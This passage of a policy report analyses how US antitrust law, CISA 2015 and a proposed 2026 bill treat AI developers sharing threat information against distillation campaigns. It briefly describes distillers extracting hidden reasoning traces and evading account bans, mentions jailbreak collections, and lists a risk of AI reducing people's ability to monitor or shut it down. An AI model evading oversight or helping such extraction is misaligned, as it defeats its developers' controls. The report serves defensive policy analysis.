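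Both tests require an agreement. If Anthropic and Google each ban the same account for their own reasons, they have not made an agreement. However, a court can infer one from circumstantial evidence, and private messages between the companies shortly before both bans are the sort of evidence a plaintiff would look for.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both bring civil antitrust cases, and the DOJ can also prosecute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own states' laws. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and a federal administration sympathetic to the developers can't prevent those suits. Those who win under federal law get three times their losses plus legal fees. If a start-up lost $2 million because three developers unlawfully agreed to cut it off, it could claim $6 million and collect all of it from any one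 of them.

A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society's ethics code barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because, under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and competitors cannot justify one by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

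In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether AI companies could jointly slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One expert thought the engineers' case arguably bars the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models to keep them from distillers, they could not justify the delay on public safety alone. Sharing a stolen card's fingerprint is much easier to defend, because the developers still compete as before. Less fraud also means lower costs and more reliable service for paying customers, and the rule of reason counts those benefits.

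### What is safe to share

The best precedent for sharing fingerprints is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). At the time, American builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price, without having to take all of it. Some used a single job to get such contracts from several manufacturers, and if the price rose they took far more cement than the job needed. The manufacturers' trade association collected details of the contracts so that its members could spot duplicates, and it circulated lists of customers who were behind on their payments. The Supreme Court allowed both practices because the information helped members protect themselves from fraud and the government had not shown any agreement about how they would use it.

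Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to gypsum manufacturers who phoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers.

The kind of information therefore matters most. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* that an exchange is riskier if the information is strategic, is recent or identifies particular companies. Threat indicators raise the risk on the last two factors, because a card's fingerprint is useful only while the distiller is using the card, and it concerns one customer. The agencies' former safe harbour for exchanges of information, which the DOJ abandoned in 2023, required the data to be more than three months old and to come from at least five companies, so A's message to B and C would have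 failed both conditions. But those conditions suit surveys of prices and wages, where fresh figures help companies to coordinate, whereas a stolen card's fingerprint reveals nothing about what A plans to charge.

No court appears to have ruled on an exchange about distillation, so the ratings below are a judgement based on these general rules.

| Item | What a competitor could learn | Antitrust risk |
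|---|---|---|
| Network addresses used in an attack | Where the attacker connects from | Low |
| Hashed prompts | Whether it has received an identical prompt | Low |
| Account indicators, such as card fingerprints | Whether it has the same suspect customer | Low for suspects, higher for a full customer list |
| Detection methods | How the developer finds distillers | Low, unless the companies also agree to limit their products |
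| Customer names | Who buys from whom | Fairly low for proven fraud, high for honest customers |
| Unannounced prices | What it will have to match | High |
| Unannounced release dates | When it will face a new product | High |
| An agreement to refuse the same customer | How the others will treat that customer | High |

Developers have the clearest antitrust support for sharing network addresses. The 2014 DOJ and FTC policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats focuses on technical data such as addresses and the signatures of known threats, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. The statement gives less support for sharing richer information. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute, points out that the statement leaves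 out anything that might reveal important business details or affect prices, and that distillation cases could involve a lot of user data.

Sharing hashed prompts carries little legal risk but is of limited use. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing one word produces a completely different code, so developers would miss a distiller who sends thousands of variations of the same prompt. They could catch more by sharing the prompts themselves, but that would give customers' writing to a competitor, which is a privacy problem even where antitrust law allows it.

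Competitors can usually share technical knowledge such as detection methods lawfully, but agreeing on how to act on it can create antitrust risk. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed how attackers extract hidden reasoning, and then all promised to show customers shorter summaries of it. They would have agreed on how much customers get for their money. A developer that shortens its summaries alone might lose customers to one that doesn't, and section 1 exists to protect that kind of competition.

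Prices and release dates can also seem relevant to security. Heavy use relative to the subscription price can point to distillation, and distillers move to new models quickly, so a developer might want to warn other developers before it launches a model. It can avoid the antitrust problem by using only published prices and sending the warning after the launch.

### Refusing the same customer

An agreement to refuse a customer goes further than an exchange of information, because each developer gives up its freedom to decide for itself. Antitrust lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott. The Supreme Court condemned one in 1941, in a case that resembles the distillation dispute. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, who designed and made dresses, refused to sell to shops that stocked cheaper copies of their designs. The guild said it was defending its members against wrongful copying.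 The Court answered that, even if the law treated copying as a wrong, competitors were not entitled to combine and restrain trade to punish it.

The leading developers would also be acting jointly against copying and against companies that compete with them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed never to sell to Moonshot, a plaintiff could argue that three rivals had shut out a fourth. The developers would have a better defence than the guild had, because the distillers used false identities and stolen cards. A court would probably also judge the agreement under the rule of reason. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally reserved the per se rule for boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their rivals need. Closed models might count as something rivals need, but a customer refused by the three developers could still turn to another developer or an open-weight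 model.

Still, these are arguments to make at trial, and a company's lawyers want to avoid a trial. It is safer to do what the cement manufacturers did. Developer A tells B and C what it found, and B and C each check their own records, make their own decisions and note their reasons. The distiller may still lose every account without the developers having agreed to close them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

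Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement that lets members share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities. The threat information they may share includes likely attackers and cyber-threat indicators, so the agreement already seems to cover data such as a card fingerprint.

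The same month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation described the attackers' methods and the skills they target. It warned that each method also has innocent uses and recommended no specific countermeasures.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began using the Forum to share information that helps detect distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026). Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that the companies wanted assurance that sharing this information would not lead to antitrust action.

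They evidently didn't feel they had it by June. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said antitrust concerns were the reason they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is consistent with the April report, which covered only detection. The gap is still striking, because Anthropic had by then spent months describing the campaigns in public.

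*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and says that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. It does not ask for an exemption, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying, so the omission doesn't show that guidance would satisfy its members.

The Forum also leaves out companies that distillers use. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and that no start-ups or smaller companies are members. Small aggregators don't belong either, although they may be the only ones who know who their customers are. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

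If the six largest developers share information that makes their services safer but keep it from smaller competitors, they could also face an antitrust complaint over that exclusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would deny a safe harbour to collaborations that exclude others without a technical or investment-based reason. But the companies may have good reasons to be selective. After Elon Musk's testimony about xAI, for example, OpenAI might hesitate to show xAI how it catches distillers.

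### Getting an answer in advance

A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter. The DOJ replies that it has no present intention of suing, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. The DOJ can still change its mind after a favourable letter, and the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The FTC gives advisory opinions, which have similar limits.

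Both procedures often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for AI security. They are too slow for a developer that needs to warn others about an attack the same day, but the Forum could ask once about a standing arrangement that lists the indicators members will exchange and requires each member to decide alone how to respond. The electricity industry's research institute got a favourable letter in 2000 for a similar plan to exchange cybersecurity information. The agencies can also work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

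The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection, because it binds courts. They must judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason, in both state and federal antitrust cases. If the partners notify the DOJ and FTC, a successful plaintiff gets only its actual losses, so the start-up in the earlier example would receive $2 million instead of $6 million. A defendant that wins can sometimes recover its legal fees.

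Just Security argues that this route will generally be unavailable, because the Act protects people who make or perform a contract, and fast-moving research is often too informal to involve one. That objection is weaker for the Forum, whose members have all signed an information-sharing agreement. The Act's scope is a bigger problem. It covers joint experiments and exchanges of research information, so it might well protect a project to build a better distillation detector, but it is less clear that a daily exchange of card fingerprints counts as research. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products, so it would not protect a joint decision to refuse a customer.

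### The missing guidelines

Companies used to have general guidance as well. In 2000 the DOJ and FTC published guidelines explaining how they would analyse collaborations among competitors. The guidelines set out "safety zones", which normally protected collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and research ventures that faced at least three comparable independent efforts.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions or address new technologies such as AI. They left the 2014 cyber statement in force but did not replace the guidelines.

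On February 23, 2026, under the Trump administration, the two agencies asked the public what to include in new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute was among several groups that asked for a section on AI safety and security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines on July 1. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* later reported a senior US official's view that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In mid-November, most of the experts on the Chamber's panel still saw a need for guidance on AI safety.

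The old guidelines would not have done much for the largest developers, though their withdrawal may have made companies more uncertain, as Just Security says. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped these developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had trouble arguing that they held only a fifth of any market for advanced models. Anthropic was already asking for antitrust guidance on safety work in June 2023, when the guidelines were still in force. New guidelines would need to address threat indicators specifically to make much difference.

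### Law, rivalry and secrecy

Antitrust law may not be the main reason developers don't share information with each other. A Just Security article argues that it is a central factor and reports that employees of leading developers often say so in private. The article supports an exemption but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

Lawyers who have looked at the question tend to think developers could do more under existing law. Felstead expects courts to uphold most safety collaborations. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins likewise concludes, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

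The federal government has also given developers little reason to fear a case over threat indicators. Ryan Baasch of the White House National Economic Council said in March that concentration in AI did "not seem to be a problem", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The White House's April memo on distillation promised to help companies coordinate against the attacks. However, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he was talking about agreements to limit AI development, which are far riskier than exchanging card fingerprints.

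The companies' own conduct suggests that the law is not the whole explanation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, evidently with their lawyers' approval and without an exemption. Anthropic also said in February 2026 that other companies had seen some of the same distillers on their services, so some companies were already sharing information before the arrangement Bloomberg reported. Felstead wrote in 2025 that no leading developer had yet asked the DOJ to review a safety collaboration. He suggests that they feared an unclear answer, which would leave them worse off. That is a reasonable worry, but the Forum has existed since 2023, and even a slow review could have finished by now.

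Developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet as well. A company that explains its detector gives away work it paid for, and if the explanation leaks, distillers can use it. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts shows competitors how many got past the company's checks. Distillers are also paying customers, so a less scrupulous competitor might ignore a developer's warning and take the revenue. But US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Tech Brew's summary. That loss gives the companies a strong shared interest in stopping it, and probably explains why they began cooperating.

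The pattern Meserole described fits both explanations. Lawyers would be most nervous about discussing countermeasures, because the discussion could easily turn into an agreement on whom to refuse or what to withhold from customers. But countermeasures also include better classifiers, whose design competitors could probably discuss lawfully and might prefer to keep secret. Private suits are a real risk for joint action, but a much less convincing reason for A not to tell B and C about a stolen card. The DOJ and FTC could find out how much the law matters by stating publicly that developers may exchange threat indicators and detection methods. If developers still shared little after that, antitrust law would no longer be a good explanation.

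## The cybersecurity law on which the safe harbour is modelled

Companies that wanted to warn competitors about hackers once faced the same uncertainty. Their lawyers advised that sharing information with rivals could raise antitrust concerns, and for years the government offered only informal reassurance. Congress then exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which has the same initials as the agency CISA. Supporters of a bill to protect AI developers cite CISA 2015 as their precedent, and the bill borrows some of the law's definitions.

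### From sharing centres to a statute

Banking, electricity and other industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres in the late 1990s. A member that suffers an attack sends its centre the details, such as the network address the attack came from. The centre's staff check the report and warn the other members, and they can leave out the name of the company that sent it. A bank can therefore alert its rivals without admitting to them that hackers got in. The US government plans a similar centre for AI.

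The DOJ reviewed a few exchanges of technical information in advance. In 1998 it raised no objection to manufacturers' plan to share fixes for the Year 2000 bug, which made old software misread dates after 1999. But it said it would be concerned if they used the programme as cover to exchange prices or shun certain suppliers. The electricity research institute's plan, which received a favourable letter in 2000, covered sharing good practice and details of security weaknesses, and perhaps later live information about attacks. It ruled out discussing equipment prices or recommending vendors.

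In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* cited these letters and applied the same reasoning to every industry. The agencies wrote that when companies share threat information, their purpose is almost always to protect their networks, and that most of the information is very technical. A competitor cannot learn future prices from the signature of a computer virus, so sharing it was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition".

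By then, the DOJ had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange, the electricity institute's, so companies' reluctance seems to have come more from cautious legal advice than from actual cases. Lawrence's *Soft on Crime* called the 2014 statement redundant. The statement also left private plaintiffs and the states free to sue. An earlier bill would have given companies firmer protection but had stalled in Congress, partly because of privacy concerns, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014).

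CISA 2015 became law twenty months after the statement. Just Security acknowledges that the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, but argues that it made antitrust law's limits far more certain.

### What the law protects

The antitrust exemption is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Private companies can exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, without violating antitrust law. They don't need to notify the government or sign a contract first. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption binds private plaintiffs. It also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

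A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) lists several kinds, including suspicious probing of a system, ways of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, and any other feature of a threat that a company may lawfully disclose. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a classifier that recognises attacks. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system, which might rule out sharing a method for spoiling the answers a distiller trains on.

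Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, competitors protected by the law still can't fix prices, divide up markets, organise a boycott, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. OpenAI could tell Anthropic which proxy server a group of hackers used, but the two companies could not agree to refuse a customer.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the indicator or by using software. This duty covers only information that the company knows is about a specific person. A developer that shared thousands of a reseller's prompts might not know whose names were in them. The requests that Moonshot relayed show how much private data such prompts can contain.

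The law also protects companies from other kinds of lawsuit, such as privacy claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss a suit over monitoring or sharing that followed the rules. Companies have no duty to share or act on a warning they receive.

An honest customer could therefore have little recourse after a mistaken report. The customer might argue that the report wasn't a threat indicator because there was no threat, but Congress did not specify how courts should treat sincere mistakes. The law protects sharing the report but not what the recipient does next, so a customer with good grounds could still sue a developer for closing the account.

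A company that shares indicators with the government generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to get the protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code requires that channel to pass the indicators automatically to other departments, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. Officials may use the indicators only for listed purposes, such as countering cyber threats and prosecuting fraud, identity theft or the theft of trade secrets. They can't release the indicators under freedom of information laws, and generally can't use them to regulate a company's lawful activities. Companies can still report a suspected crime directly to the FBI.

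### Whether a distillation campaign counts

The antitrust exemption applies only to information or help meant to counter a "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code defines this as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. The definition excludes cases in which a customer has only broken a consumer licence or the terms of a consumer service.

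Congress limited that exclusion to consumer agreements, and developers usually have separate terms for businesses that use the API. The exclusion also applies only when the customer has done nothing worse than break the terms. A distillation campaign that falls outside the exclusion must still meet the main definition. That is harder, because a distiller mostly receives answers that any customer could get, without disrupting the service or exposing anyone else's data.

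No court appears to have applied the definition to distillation, so its application to the following cases is uncertain.

Suppose a company opens an account in its real name, pays for it, and trains a competing model on the answers. If it uses a personal subscription, the exclusion almost certainly applies. If it has a business contract, the exclusion may not apply, but the company has still done nothing more than break the contract by training on answers it was allowed to see. Developers would be unwise to rely on the law when sharing the company's details.

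The argument is stronger when the distiller has used a false identity. The law defines security controls to include management and operational measures as well as technical ones. A developer could argue that its identity checks and regional blocks are such controls, and that a distiller who used fake company documents has defeated them. The distiller could answer that the checks only restrict who may buy the product and don't protect the system from harm. A court could reasonably accept either argument. The developer would probably have a stronger case if it had examined documents than if it had only asked for a name.

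A stolen API key is the clearest case, because anyone who uses it enters another customer's account without permission. A stolen payment card is a harder case. Using the card is a crime, so the exclusion doesn't apply, but paying with someone else's money does not by itself harm the developer's computer systems. In the earlier example, developer A could not be sure that the exemption covered sending a stolen card's fingerprint to B and C unless it also had evidence of other conduct, such as an attempt to get around a ban.

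A distiller who returns after a ban has a weaker defence than one who gave a false name at the start, because the developer has already withdrawn permission and the distiller has used a new identity or a proxy to get past the block. Sokhansanj makes a similar distinction under the federal anti-hacking law, which he thinks could cover evading a cutoff but generally doesn't cover an ordinary breach of terms.

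The kind of output can matter as much as the account. Developers keep full reasoning traces secret, so a method of extracting them threatens the confidentiality of information on the system, even if the distiller opened the account honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic could make a good case that the exemption already lets them share information about these methods and how to block them.

Developers might also use the law's bar on lawsuits to defeat private antitrust suits over some exchanges that the antitrust exemption does not cover. The law authorises companies to share indicators to fix a security vulnerability as well as to counter a threat, and the bar covers both purposes. However, a court might decide that Congress meant the narrower antitrust provision to govern antitrust cases.

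People who work on the issue disagree about how far the law covers AI risks. Just Security argues that it focuses on traditional cybersecurity and does not cover the current AI risks. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he also said the law should "absolutely" define things like distillation attacks.

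Daniel's position fits the text better. Stolen keys, extraction of hidden reasoning and probably evasion of bans are close to what Congress had in mind in 2015. The doubts about false names and stolen cards are more serious in practice, because much of what developers know about a campaign is account and payment details. The DOJ and FTC could explain how they read the definition, as Sokhansanj suggests, but private plaintiffs could still disagree.

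### What the reviews found

The 2015 law is often cited as a precedent for an AI exemption, but there is little evidence of how much it increased sharing between companies. Congress required inspectors general to report every two years on how the government handles the indicators it receives, but did not require them to measure sharing between companies, which the antitrust exemption was meant to encourage.

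The reviews cover Automated Indicator Sharing, the DHS system for exchanging indicators in real time, in the most detail. The department's inspector general found early growth in both participants and volume but also called for better information (DHS OIG, 2020). Two years later, it reported that the number of non-federal participants had risen by 13%, but that progress on quality was limited (DHS OIG, 2022).

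The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped contributing, which suggests that the system had depended heavily on a single source. The agency spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but The Record reported that it could not give the inspector general a detailed breakdown.

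The government was also slow to pass on what it learned. A joint review by several inspectors general found that some agencies were reluctant to share companies' indicators widely and that classification hindered sharing, according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. The automated system sent everyone the same all-inclusive feed, which would be little use to an AI developer looking for a few hundred distillers' accounts among millions of indicators about viruses and break-ins.

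The reviews show that legal permission, even with a free government service and tens of millions of dollars, is not enough to make people share useful information. The antitrust exemption may still have worked. Companies may have avoided the government's system because they got better information from their own industry's centre, where the exemption also protects them.

### Expiry and short extensions

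Congress let the law expire on its end date of September 30, 2025. Since then it has been in force only through temporary extensions attached to government funding bills. One ran until September 30, 2026, and another extended the law to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The law had lapsed twice by late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

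Roll Call reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal because he wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute has little to do with sharing threat indicators. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA.

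Peters has proposed extending the law through fiscal year 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a similar extension. Business groups began a new campaign in November to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Renewal should become easier in January, when Paul loses the chair as Democrats take control of the Senate.

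If the law lapses, information already shared stays protected, because the U.S. Code keeps the law in effect for earlier actions, but new exchanges lose the exemption. If Congress let the law expire on December 11, a list of proxies that Anthropic sent to Google on December 10 would keep whatever protection it had, but an update sent on December 12 would have none. The update would probably still be lawful under ordinary antitrust rules, and the 2014 statement has no expiry date. But AI developers in a standing exchange need rules their lawyers can rely on from month to month.

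Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. The exemption may matter less than its supporters think, or companies with established arrangements may have expected Congress to restore the law and seen no reason to stop. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share information or expanding their sharing. AI developers are in that position, since they are only beginning to cooperate against distillation.

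Daniel favours a medium-term extension of the law as it stands, to give Congress time to add definitions for AI. An amendment could settle the doubts about false identities and stolen cards without a separate exemption. But AI developers' protection would then depend on Congress renewing a law it has repeatedly allowed to expire.

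## The proposed antitrust exemption, clause by clause

A bill in Congress would create a separate exemption for AI, with no expiry date, that would settle several of these doubts. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced it on July 23, 2026. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries and other dangers from advanced AI.

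The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is a nine-page U.S. Senate bill with two main provisions. A sharing clause lets companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, and a delay clause lets them agree to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. The bill only changes how antitrust law treats the companies that cooperate, and does not make distillation illegal.

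Small companies could use the exemption because it covers any "non-Federal entity", a term from CISA 2015 that includes businesses, non-profits and state governments but not foreign powers. An aggregator or a bank could therefore join an exchange of information about stolen cards. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so Google could lend another developer a classifier as well as describe how it works.

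The exemption would also cover most state antitrust suits. Like CISA 2015, the bill covers a state law only if it is consistent with the federal antitrust laws, but it adds that a state law is consistent unless it conflicts with them. A state might still argue that its stricter rule conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption.

### The six covered risks

Both clauses apply only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", of which the bill lists six. Each is a potential danger, so companies don't have to wait for the harm to happen.

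- Foreign misuse. A "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or an entity it owns, controls or directs, could steal, distil, train or deploy AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Weapons. AI could substantially help someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Infrastructure. AI could disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
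- Loss of oversight. AI could substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, restrict access to it or shut it down.
- Self-improvement. AI could improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the four dangers above.
- Unauthorised access. AI could be vulnerable to access that creates a substantial risk of any of the other five dangers, or that a covered nation or an entity it controls directs or benefits from.

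The item on foreign misuse names distillation, but it may not fit the companies that Anthropic accused. The Chinese state does not own Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba outright. The joint advisory said the campaigns probably took place with the Chinese government's awareness, but that does not establish that the government directed them.

The item on unauthorised access fits better, because it covers access "for the benefit of" a covered nation and doesn't require a significant threat to national security. Developers could argue that China benefits when its leading AI companies improve, whoever owns them. A sceptical court might reply that every successful Chinese company benefits China in that sense, so Congress must have meant something narrower. Developers could also argue that a distilled model would help people build weapons, in which case the distiller's nationality wouldn't matter. Anthropic's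 finding that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological and cyber capabilities would support this argument, but a court would want to see the data.

The item on loss of oversight is about AI that weakens people's control, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a reseller. It does mention "deceptive" and "evasive" activity, and a reseller that keeps getting around bans also makes it harder for a developer to restrict access to its model.

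An American company that distils a rival's model would usually fall outside the list. Elon Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. The bill would help OpenAI warn others about this only if the distillation created one of the other listed dangers. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which already treats most exchanges of threat indicators leniently.

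### Systematic querying as unauthorised access

The bill defines "unauthorized access" to include "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". It also covers tampering with a model or its training data, and copying a model's weights or other nonpublic information, which would probably include hidden reasoning.

The definition doesn't depend on how the distiller got the account, which settles most of the doubts under CISA 2015 about false names and stolen cards. It also has no exception for customers who only break the terms of service, so a company that opened an account honestly and then trained a competing model on the answers could count as an unauthorised user.

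The definition is less clear about customers who have permission. Suppose a developer licenses a university to collect its model's answers and train a small student model on them. That is systematic querying designed to distil, so a literal reading would treat it as unauthorised even though the developer allowed it. A court would probably reject that reading, because the definition starts with "unauthorized access or use" and the rest of the list can be read as examples. An earlier draft put "unauthorized" in front of the whole list, which made it clear that permitted querying was not covered.

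The definition applies only to the exemption. It gives developers no new right to sue a distiller and does not change what counts as unauthorised access under the federal anti-hacking law.

### Conditions for sharing

The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it qualifies. It must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The plaintiff still has to prove an antitrust violation, so a company can win the case even if this defence fails.

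Courts often can't decide a defence like this until both sides have exchanged evidence. A customer that lost its accounts might therefore get to read the developers' messages about the customer before a judge ruled on the exemption. CISA 2015 gives companies more protection because it requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over information sharing that complies with it.

The bill doesn't define good faith, but the term would presumably cover sincere mistakes, because the permitted purposes include "identifying" and "investigating" a risk, and investigators are sometimes wrong. If so, a customer whom a developer reported by mistake would have little chance of winning an antitrust case over the report.

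The bill's "exclusive purpose" requirement allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have other purposes, but the bill gives no percentage. Suppose two fraud teams spend an hour comparing stolen cards. They would be unlikely to lose the exemption if they also spent one minute discussing a conference they might sponsor, but they probably would if they spent twenty minutes discussing which large customers were unhappy with a competitor.

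The developers' commercial interest is harder to assess, because catching distillers protects their revenue and a plaintiff could call that a second purpose. For threat indicators, a court would probably treat the protected revenue as a side effect of better security, because otherwise hardly any company could use the exemption. But the developers would risk losing the exemption if they described the exchange in their messages as a way to keep a rival from catching up.

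A company that receives information must use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, it could show another developer's indicators to its fraud investigators but not to its sales staff. If developer A sends developer B a list and B's sales staff use it to find new customers, B loses the exemption. Developer A appears to keep its exemption if it acted in good faith. In a regular exchange, every member receives information, so each would need such controls.

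The sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, "boycotting" or exchanges of price or cost information. CISA 2015 has a similar list, but it also includes customer lists and future competitive plans, which the new bill omits. Developers would therefore have more freedom to name suspect customers. They could also try to justify exchanging release dates, but they would still have to show that the purpose was security.

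The bill covers only antitrust law. Unlike CISA 2015, it neither protects companies from privacy claims nor requires them to remove unrelated personal information before sharing. A developer that sent another company thousands of a reseller's prompts could qualify for the exemption and still face a privacy suit from the people named in them.

### Agreements to delay or limit AI

The delay clause has no equivalent in CISA 2015. It lets companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" that delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI.

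The delay clause could cover the countermeasures that the Frontier Model Forum's members have been reluctant to discuss. Developers could exchange a classifier or explain how attackers extract hidden reasoning under the sharing clause. But if they then agreed to show all their customers shorter reasoning summaries, they would need the delay clause, and they would have to argue that shorter summaries limit the deployment or use of AI.

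The clause could also cover agreements unrelated to distillation, such as one among developers to slow down or pause because of the danger of self-improving AI. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Before they start, the companies must send written notice to the head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for a reply or get the DOJ's approval, so this is much quicker than a business review letter. But the DOJ's silence would not protect the companies from a private suit, and they would still have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

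The public would not see the notices, because the bill exempts them from freedom of information requests. The DOJ could use them only when seeking an injunction under the bill. A customer might therefore never learn why several developers had postponed their models at the same time. If the customer found out and sued, however, the companies would probably have to produce their copy of the notice to show that they had met the clause's conditions.

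The Attorney General can ask a court to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The exemption does not block such an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the covered risks. For example, three careful developers might hold back their models while a fourth with weaker safeguards released its own, and distillers might all move to the fourth. A court could then end the agreement even if the three had meant well. Private plaintiffs couldn't use this second ground, and it would not make the companies liable for damages.

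The sponsors' summary describes stricter rules than the bill contains. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies must notify the DOJ "before any coordinated action". The bill requires notice only under the delay clause, so two developers could exchange indicators without telling the government. The summary also lists boycotts and price-fixing among the conduct the bill doesn't protect, but doesn't mention that these exclusions apply only to the sharing clause. A court would follow the bill's text where the two differ.

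### How the text changed between June and July

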